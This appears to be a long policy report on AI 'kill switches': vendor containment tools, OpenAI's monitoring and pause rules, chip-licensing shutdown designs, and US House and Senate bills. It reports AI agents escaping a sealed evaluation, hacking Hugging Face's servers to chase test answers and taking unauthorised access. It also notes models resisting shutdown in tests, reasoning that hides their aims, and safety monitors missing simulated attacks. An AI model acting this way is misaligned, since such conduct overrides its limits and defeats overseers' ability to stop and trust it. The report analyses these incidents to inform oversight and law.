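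MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains that, before the switch can work, a customer must register each agent under its own identity and apply two policies to every gateway through which its agents reach a model. The first policy flags suspicious behaviour, and the second blocks a flagged agent. The switch does nothing at a gateway without these policies, and the first detects nothing until an administrator gives it at least one rule. The software also never quarantines an agent without a person's review, so a block that may take seconds to apply can be delayed for as long as a warning goes unread, such as over a weekend.

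Stopping an AI agent does not undo the actions it has already started. Logan Kelly of the software vendor Waxell pointed out that a terminated agent's digital keys still work, that commands it has already sent will still take effect, and that any agents it started may still be running. For example, a hard stop at 10:00 will not cancel an order that a company's purchasing agent placed at 9:59. If that agent had passed some of its work to a second agent, the second one will keep ordering.

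Revoking credentials solves part of this problem. MuleSoft promised in its announcement that the switch would also revoke an agent's tokens, the temporary passes that let it into other systems, and that this would hold even if the agent tried to evade it. But the setup guide describes only the block at the gateways.

Okta, whose software manages companies' logins, has told customers that its kill switch for AI agents is entirely manual. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the server that authorises it. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too. If tokens last an hour and are not revoked, an agent could keep working for most of an hour after it is disabled.

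### A model inside its developer's own systems

A developer can withdraw a model from customers and still run it internally. It also trains and tests models that no customer has used. OpenAI revised its emergency procedure for this internal work after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the automated monitoring that starts the procedure. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). They pass possible problems to slower, more thorough AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written out. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have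 another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, even if everyone followed the procedure. But the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the run going. Training runs are expensive, so staff who had to prove the danger before stopping one would be tempted to wait for more evidence.

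OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. The company estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems, which would remove both the half-hour of human deliberation and the human check on false alarms.

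OpenAI took much longer to restart its models than to stop them. After the July incident, it immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then had to decide what could safely resume, one workload at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

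All this depends on the monitors detecting the problem. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew this and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

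A rule that staff must act within 30 minutes of an alert doesn't help if the monitor misses the attack. Axios reported that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to test it. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time, caught 12 only sometimes, and missed 20 every time. The attacks were deliberately difficult, and the figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

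### The servers

The operator of a data centre can stop a model without any help from the software, by cutting the servers' power or disconnecting them from the network. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

The two methods have different side effects. A disconnected model may keep running, but it can no longer reach anything outside, and investigators can examine the machines as they were. Cutting power to the servers stops the model for certain, but it also shuts down everything else on them, which in a shared data centre may include other companies' websites and records. Large data centres have batteries and generators, so an electricity company that cut off a site would not necessarily stop the model.

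A developer may serve the same model from several data centres that belong to different cloud companies, and all of those companies would have to act to shut it down. Vermeer thought local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but he called a worldwide shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". Defenders could use ordinary security tools to isolate a system that had spread, if they knew where it was running. Vermeer has also studied "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system in the worst cases. That idea is far more speculative, and it would mean releasing a second autonomous system.

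### Chips that stop without permission

Chips that needed a current licence to run could be disabled without anyone having to find them. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such "operating licences" for AI chips. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module that blocked the chip unless it had approved software and an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS's main concern was smuggling. A chip that reached a forbidden buyer would stop working when its licence ran out, wherever it was. Using the same mechanism to shut down a dangerous AI system would be an extension of the proposal.

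Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked out a more detailed design. It relies on licences running out because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, perhaps shielded and with no internet connection. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control some essential part of the chip's work, and each would go through the same steps:

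1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance of computing operations is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
3. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip.

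The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The large number of blocks defends against physical tampering, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Suppose a regulator licenses 70,000 chips for seven days at a time and staggers the renewals so that 10,000 licences expire each day. If it stops renewing them one Monday morning, 60,000 chips are still running on Tuesday morning and 35,000 on Thursday evening, and the last ones stop the following Monday. The chips run for an average of three and a half days after the decision, so together they do as much computing as all 70,000 would in that time.

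The effect depends on what the chips are doing. A training run that needed nearly all of them would be disrupted by Tuesday. An agent breaking into banks might need only a few machines and could continue until the end of the week. Petrie's design also measures the allowance in operations rather than days, so an owner who expected a refusal could make a licence last longer by running the chips slowly.

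Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, since the average delay is half the length of a licence. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip might need a fresh signal every minute, which would cut the average delay to 30 seconds. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues for limits on advanced AI, describes allowances so small that a model would need almost continuous relicensing. With one-minute licences, however, a one-minute network failure would stop every chip. With staggered seven-day licences, a one-hour failure would stop only about one chip in 168, even if every owner renewed at the last moment. Petrie therefore recommended licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

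This makes licensing better suited to smuggled chips, or to an owner who defies the law for months, than to an agent that can do its damage in an afternoon. Licensing would also make the signing keys a target. A thief who had them could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie's remedies include keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign.

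### How close chip licensing is

When Anthony Aguirre praised Trump's April remark, he said the Future of Life Institute had already prototyped hardware shutdown and that Nvidia could surely provide it at scale. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a prototype, demonstrated with a start-up called Mithril Security, for leasing a model to a customer who could not be trusted with its weights. The customer runs the model on its own machines, inside an "enclave", a protected area of the processor that the customer cannot read or alter. The model's owner can see how much the customer uses it and switch the model off remotely.

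The demonstration ran on Intel's general-purpose processors, which are slow for AI. The institute described it as "not necessarily deployable as is", partly because it was still vulnerable to some attacks on the hardware. It also controlled only one leased model, and the customer could have run any other program on the same processor. The demonstration supports Aguirre's claim that a remote off-switch is possible, but it is weak evidence that Nvidia could soon build one that withstands a determined attacker.

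*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton thesis (Forzani, 2026), describes a trusted monitor outside the AI system that sends a 64-byte encrypted message to a hardware module, which then slows or disables the chips. No software can bypass the module, because it has no software interface for that purpose. This method could act much faster than an expiring licence, but the message has to reach the machine, so it suits cooperative data centres better than smuggled chips.

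Much of the technology that licensing needs is already on the market. CNAS noted that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses similar ones to check that its data-centre chips have not been compromised. The makers did not design these mechanisms to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough.

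Progress since then has been slow. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and put on-chip metering, the category that includes Petrie's off-switch, among those that still "require R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The review repeated the estimate of 18 months to four years for development and added four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread. If work had started in earnest that month, licensing would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

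Some of the delay is political. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who has designed computer chips, called for time-limited licences and location checks. The proposed Chip Security Act adopted only the location checks. CAIS Action Fund, which supported the bill, stressed that these checks would not create a kill switch. In August 2025, Nvidia rejected the idea of putting kill switches in its chips, according to *Kill Switch Or Chaos?* in the technology newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

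Opponents also worry about what else a regulator might do with licences. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) pointed out that operators could lose the use of their chips for refusing to report what they were doing with them. CNAS intended this as a way to enforce legally required checks. Whether it is acceptable depends on who issues the licences and whether an operator can appeal.

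### What remains out of reach

A developer cannot switch off stolen or open-weight copies of its model. Chip licensing could stop such copies even if nobody knew where they were, but only if they ran on chips that had the licensing mechanism. CNAS proposed the mechanism primarily for data-centre chips and envisaged at most limited versions for consumer hardware, which can run many smaller models.

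Another limitation of a basic licence is that it would control whether a chip runs, but not which model runs on it. To stop one open-weight model, a regulator would have to stop every licensed chip that might be running it, including chips used for weather forecasts or medical research. Under a companion proposal from CNAS, chips would produce verifiable evidence of what they had computed. That could let a regulator stop fewer chips, but it needs still more technology that is not ready.

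National borders are another obstacle. In September 2026, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported the objection that a British switch would leave the country exposed to systems built in the United States. An American switch would similarly leave the United States exposed to a developer whose servers and chips were in China. CNAS argued that chip licensing would need agreement from only a few countries, because a small group of American allies controls the supply chain for the most advanced chips. Ansari warned that this advantage is shrinking and may not last much longer than the technology takes to develop.

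A shutdown can succeed technically and still do serious harm. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warned that it could disrupt daily operations around the world and advised organisations to have a plan. For example, a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages needs a second supplier or staff who can take over. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI has proposed drills in which every advanced AI service would shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that did not comply. Five minutes is too short to show how a hospital would manage for 18 days, but it would reveal which services fail immediately and which developers cannot stop their models.

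### Gates's objection

Bill Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring to a kill switch. He is largely right that people can already shut down current systems, as long as one company controls the machines. Unplugging the cable, as Vermeer describes, would have stopped every AI incident so far that took place in a known data centre. Gates is also right that monitoring has to come first, because operators will not stop a system unless they know something is wrong.

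But OpenAI had warnings and the ability to stop its models, and it did not stop them in time. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment, and an alert on 27 June did not halt the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's answer partly supports Gates, because its best monitors were not running on those evaluations, and OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, the earlier warnings went to people who had no clear duty to stop anything.

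Vermeer told Hall that a company would have little incentive to use a switch, even one that was easy to build, because a shutdown costs money and may help its competitors. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thought a switch was hopeless without policies that settled in advance how a company would respond.

The German broadcaster DW raised the similar argument that a kill switch should be unnecessary if officials examine models before release, but noted that this review is voluntary. OpenAI's models also caused their damage during testing, before a review of the finished product could have prevented it.

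In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so Gates's confidence that people can switch current systems off needs some qualification. These results are a good reason to put the switch where the model cannot reach it, as Forzani's design does, and to test it regularly. The monitoring Gates wants would do more good if the law also required whoever received a serious alert to stop the system, unless they could quickly show it was false.

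## The AI Kill Switch Act in the House

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. The bill was meant to ensure that people could stop such models, and it would create a statutory power to order a shutdown, which the government had lacked in April. Its sponsors said it addressed both the OpenAI break-in and the problem that had led the Commerce Department to restrict Anthropic's models in June. On a close reading, the bill might not have applied to the break-in and almost certainly would not have applied to the Anthropic problem.

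### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were running on its models.

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their usual refusals and given them 898 difficult tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved, in an environment with no direct internet access. In a fuller account on 26 August, OpenAI described how stuck agents found a way onto the internet, left each other messages and searched for the answers. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face users' login details exposed online. Over the next two days, the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. One wrote in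 its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

Much of this did not even help the agents cheat. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading also checked how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

The harm was small compared with the access the agents gained. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or data. The agents used four accounts on other companies' services, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the activity on its systems when OpenAI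 contacted the company.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office blamed the break-in on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. Sol took part, but OpenAI's later investigation found that an internal research model the company never meant to release had done most of it. This matters because the bill is mainly about models that companies offer to customers.

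The break-in drew attention to the bill but did not inspire it. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the copy of the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

### Which companies and models it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The bill imposes duties on companies that run such a system, or a product that includes one, and offer it to others online, if they and their affiliates earned at least $500 million in revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

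The revenue test is badly drafted. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) took it to mean revenue from the system in question. On that reading, a developer would have no duties for a new model until the January after its release at the earliest, because the model would have earned nothing the year before. The law would not have covered Fable 5, for example, when Anthropic released it in June 2026. A court could instead count revenue from all of a company's large models, which makes more sense and is probably what the sponsors intended.

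The Secretary of Homeland Security could remove the doubt by updating the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the secretary would have to do through the director of CISA within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. The secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what a system can do, how its developer releases the weights, and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI's abilities in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This flexibility is sensible because $100 million may soon buy a much more capable model, but it would largely leave an official, rather than Congress, to decide whom the law covers.

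Broadband Breakfast described the covered systems as those that companies offer to third parties, which would leave out unreleased models. The bill's text is less clear. It covers a company only if the company offers systems to customers, but it defines a covered system only by its computing cost. If OpenAI qualified by selling some of its models, its duties could therefore extend to large models that it used only internally. The bill would not cover a developer that sold nothing, even if its models were dangerous.

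Open-weight models are mostly outside the bill. Lieu acknowledged this on CNBC in August, in an interview his office republished as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called open-weight models a difficult problem because people can change them however they like after downloading them, but he did not rule out including them in an "alert system" later. The bill could still require a company that earned enough from running an open-weight model for customers to be able to stop its own service.

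### What developers would have to be able to do

CISA would have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. The company would choose the method. It would not have to build anything into the model or its chips, or give the government a switch of its own.

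According to Lieu's office, companies would also have to be able to "throttle" a model, meaning slow it down. But the bill would only require the secretary to consider mandating this, as part of a graduated set of responses that also includes disabling one of a model's abilities, suspending the model, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The graduated responses may be the most practical part of the bill, since a backup would have helped Fable's customers in June.

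The bill's main duty would add little to what a developer can already do if it runs every copy of its model, as Anthropic did in June. The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown, though CISA could add one in its rules. A developer that needed two days to shut down its model might therefore comply, although the agents at Hugging Face took about that long to go from finding exposed passwords to controlling a server.

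The bill also has no exemption for military systems, so a strict rule could require Anthropic to have the same power over Claude that the Pentagon accused it of having. The secretary could avoid this conflict when defining covered systems, but it would be better for Congress to resolve it in the statute.

### When the government could order a shutdown

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to "catastrophic harm", but the text does not use that phrase. The secretary could issue an order after any of four kinds of "covered incident":

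- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

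Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is very broad and could include an AI office assistant that cheated on a task. The bill's examples, such as a system that gains access to its own weights or disobeys instructions while dealing with critical infrastructure, do not limit the definition.

The incident must also have already happened. A model that officials considered too dangerous to run would not qualify, even if they had strong evidence. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, said it would empower the government to act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe, but under the bill's text, a credible risk matters only for the graduated responses that companies might have to prepare.

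In April, Maria Bartiromo raised the possibility of criminals using a model to attack banks. If the model followed their instructions without hiding anything from its monitors, the government would probably have to wait for $100 million in damage before it could order the developer to act.

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. In the opinion article *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) promised that officials would restrict a model first and shut it down "only when nothing less will do". The bill does not require officials to try milder steps first, though a company could argue in court that a shutdown was disproportionate.

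A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check this by inspection or audit, and the secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer, with no answer counting as a refusal. The company could therefore wait up to a week for a decision, with the model off throughout. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. These steps are a clear improvement on Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, but the order, like the letter, would have no expiry date.

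The bill allows penalties of up to $20 million for each day a company violates the emergency provisions, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that defied an order for ten days could therefore be fined up to $200 million. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) correctly reported the $20 million maximum as a daily figure, while the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported it as "per violation". The secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing a penalty if the company wanted one, and could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order. Unlike export law, the bill has no criminal penalties.

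Companies would have to report each covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Lieu's office said this would let people learn from failures instead of "only hearing about them after the fact". The reports might inform officials but not the public, because the bill exempts any non-public information in them from disclosure under freedom-of-information laws.

### Would it have applied in June or July?

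The Hugging Face break-in may not qualify, because a covered incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached another company's servers. That reading fits the exclusion's obvious purpose, which is to let developers provoke bad behaviour where it can do no harm. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI said the whole incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

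If the exclusion did not apply, the break-in would clearly count as loss of control, and nobody would have to prove $100 million in damage. If it did apply, OpenAI would not even have had to report the incident. A court could rule either way, but the sponsors could settle the matter by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion when a model escapes its test environment. It is also unclear whether the exclusion would cover other incidents that Lieu has cited. He told CNBC that advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks, but the Anthropic and Meta hacks he was referring to also happened during cybersecurity tests.

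Even on the reading that favours the government, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The agents entered its servers on 11 July, and OpenAI connected them to the intrusion on 20 July. OpenAI would then have had 15 days, until 4 August, to report it. An order could still have kept the research model off and preserved the evidence, but OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model without one.

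The June shutdown is an easier case. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had done what they asked. Nobody reported that it had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused deaths or large losses. One of the bill's examples of lost control is a system that alters its own safety restrictions, but here people had bypassed the restrictions. The researchers were also arguably red-teaming. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not have ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on those facts, and would have had even less reason to order it to withdraw Mythos 5.

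If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could still have sent its export-control letter, because the bill does not change export law. Lieu argued in his article that the episode proved the bill was needed, since officials had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that had no risk thresholds and no intermediate options. His criticism of the letter is right, but the bill would not have replaced that instrument. To replace it, Congress would need to let the government act before any incident, on the basis of a dangerous ability combined with weak safeguards, and stop officials from using export law for the same purpose.

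### The case for the bill, and the 86% poll

Lieu also made a more general argument. He wrote that if his son had $4 to buy milk that cost $5, the boy would come home without milk rather than rob a bank to make up the difference. An AI agent fixed on its goal lacks that common sense, so it can do damage without malice. The agents at Hugging Face fit this description well. Lieu compared the proposed power with those of the agencies that recall contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison supports giving the government some power over AI models after release, but those agencies can generally act on a dangerous defect before it hurts anyone, and the bill would not allow that.

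Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the groups backing the bill, said that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will "ship faster" and win customers that their competitors cannot. That may be true of businesses buying agents for sensitive work, but if control were always so profitable, developers would provide it without a law. The better argument for the bill is that a failure can harm a company like Hugging Face, which was not a party to the test and had no say in its safeguards.

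Lieu's office also claimed that 86% of voters support requiring "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute, a non-profit group, designed and ran the poll, and its report lists no outside sponsor. The institute asked respondents whether they agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 86% agreed while 6% disagreed. Agreement was 83% among Republicans and 84% among Trump voters.

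The survey took place just before the shutdown of Anthropic's models and a month before the break-in, so neither event influenced the answers. The result is good evidence that the idea is popular in both parties, but "this exact kind" is an exaggeration because the question did not specify a mechanism or mention government orders. People also tend to agree with an appealing statement when they hear no argument against it. Elsewhere in the survey, the institute asked people to choose between two policies, each paired with its strongest objection. Government-led safety standards beat company-led ones by 62% to 24%, a large margin but much narrower than on the question above.

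Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, based on another June survey, measured support for government power more directly. It found that 80% would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, while 16% thought the company should. Voters therefore seem willing to go further than Lieu and Moran's bill, which would not let anyone block a release.

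### Who decides, what stops, and on what grounds

In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who wanted kill switches had left it "dangerously unclear" who would activate them, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified. The House bill addresses some of these questions better than others.

The bill is clearest about who decides. The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order and the company would carry it out. The remaining objection is that the president can fire the secretary at will, and Judge Lin ruled in August that this administration had already punished an AI company for its public criticism. A hostile official could look for an incident at a company the president disliked, and the broad fourth category would make one easy to find. The report to Congress and the right to go to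 court offer some protection, but the court that would hear these cases upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and may defer to officials who cite national security.

Supporters can reply that officials already have this sort of power and use it without rules. The Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarised Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government can treat frontier AI as a national-security asset but has no coherent framework for deciding when, or by what standard, to do so. This is a strong reason to pass some law, but a weaker reason to pass this bill, which would add a second power without changing the existing one.

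It is less clear what an order would shut down. The secretary could order a company to "shut down such technology", which might mean one version of a model or a whole family, and might or might not include copies the company runs internally. Other businesses' products that depend on the model would also stop, and those businesses could not use the bill's appeal process, which is only for the company that received the order. The proportionality requirement should rule out the most careless orders, but to judge proportionality, officials would have to know which services depended on a model, and the bill does not require companies to tell them in advance.

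The bill's most serious weakness is the one raised by Klaassen and Frazier's question about grounds. The loss-of-control category could include trivial misbehaviour, while the bill would not cover a model that could help criminals attack a bank until the attack had succeeded. In his article, Lieu gave the example of an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April, against its instructions. If the agent used a covered model, the deletion was arguably a loss-of-control scenario. A narrow response, such as suspending the account, might have been reasonable, but nobody would shut down a model used by millions of people over it. Companies might also have to send CISA so many reports of minor cheating that its staff missed the serious ones. Limiting the category to serious harm or a real prospect of it would solve much of this and bring the bill closer to its sponsors'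 description.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* objected to lawmakers forcing companies to "embed" a switch in their AI systems. A built-in switch would attract attackers who wanted to disable every hospital or bank that relied on a model. But a company could satisfy this bill with the controls it already uses to take a model offline, which it has to protect from attackers anyway.

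### The White House and Congress

The White House does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. On the day Lieu and Moran introduced it, an official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on the break-in and was monitoring the situation. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported no administration view on the bill.

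On 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable telling them to counter the idea that Washington could remotely disable American technology abroad, according to The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026). Allies had grown more worried about this after the June restrictions on Anthropic. The House bill would have made the diplomats' job harder, since a shutdown order could cut off a model's foreign customers along with American ones.

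Neither the sponsors' July statement nor Lieu's August article mentions Trump's answer to Bartiromo, although a Republican president's agreement that there should be a kill switch could have helped a bill with a Republican co-sponsor. The sponsors may have forgotten the remark or thought it too slight to help. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Lieu instead argued for the bill by citing the administration's June restrictions on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

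At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. On 18 November, House Democrats had elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He therefore had more influence than when he introduced the bill, but very little time remained to pass it.

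The bill also had competition from the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that dealt with audits, disclosure and incident reports for frontier AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas. Lieu's bill would not override state law, and Broadband Breakfast reported that he would reject any bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards. On 19 November, Trahan's office outlined a revision that would let states keep stronger protections, but the revised text had not yet appeared. If Congress does not pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

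## The Senate's emergency-button bill and California's order

While the House bill waited in committee, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried on Wednesday 16 September 2026 to rush a bill through the Senate that would require a kill switch. Two days later, Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, signed an executive order on the subject. Both men were responding to events of the previous few weeks. There had been a growing number of reports of AI agents escaping their test environments, and a researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Neither the bill nor the order gave anyone a new power to shut down a model.

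### What Kennedy proposed

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require AI developers to install a way for people to shut a system down in an emergency, according to Giella. Kennedy told the Senate that any advanced model sold in the United States "has got to have a kill switch", according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He said the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it.

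That is the main difference from the House bill, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and seek fines from a company that refused. Kennedy's approach would suit Republicans who distrust federal agencies, and it avoids the risk of an official using the power against a company the president dislikes. But it leaves the decision to the company, which loses money when its model is shut down. Anthropic and OpenAI already had the ability Kennedy's bill would have required. In June, Anthropic thought Fable 5 was safe enough to keep selling, so it would not have pressed a button on its own. In July, OpenAI missed the warnings that should have led it to stop the models that attacked Hugging Face.

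The requirement would be more useful for a future system that is harder to stop. Kennedy was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then builds a better one still. He warned that, in the worst case, such a model could operate beyond effective human control. A switch that engineers had designed and tested beforehand would be valuable then, if someone used it while it still worked.

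### How one senator stopped it

Kennedy was due to introduce the bill on the same Wednesday, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). That evening he asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve something without a recorded vote if no senator objects. It is used mostly for uncontroversial business and would have let the bill skip a committee hearing and a long debate. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked the request by objecting.

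Headlines saying the Senate blocked the bill are therefore a little misleading, because one senator blocked a shortcut to passing it and the bill stayed alive. There was no vote, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported it. Kennedy did not sound hopeful. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say," he told Fox News (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). On the morning of his attempt, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that the chance of Congress acting before the November elections was essentially gone.

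Paul objected partly to the haste. He said the next day that it would be "crazy" to try to "regulate an entire industry" in one day on the Senate floor, and that Congress should hear from people who work in AI before deciding how to regulate it. He also thought the requirement was too open-ended and might cover search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy declined because another study could mean more delay.

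Paul was right that a bill binding a whole industry should get a hearing, at least so that someone can ask what "advanced" means. Bolt (2026) sided with him in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, published in the conservative outlet Townhall. Paul's example is less convincing. If the duty falls on whoever sells the underlying model, a clinic that uses the model to check prescriptions would not have to build anything. The clinic's main problem would be losing those checks when the developer pressed the button, and a law could address that by requiring notice or a backup.

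Kennedy also had reason to be impatient with studies. Fox News noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gathered lawmakers and technology executives three years earlier to outline a plan for AI, and that Congress had added no guardrails to AI development since.

The White House does not appear to have taken a side. Kennedy did not mention Trump's answer to Bartiromo in the remarks that reporters quoted, though it would have helped him argue against a fellow Republican.

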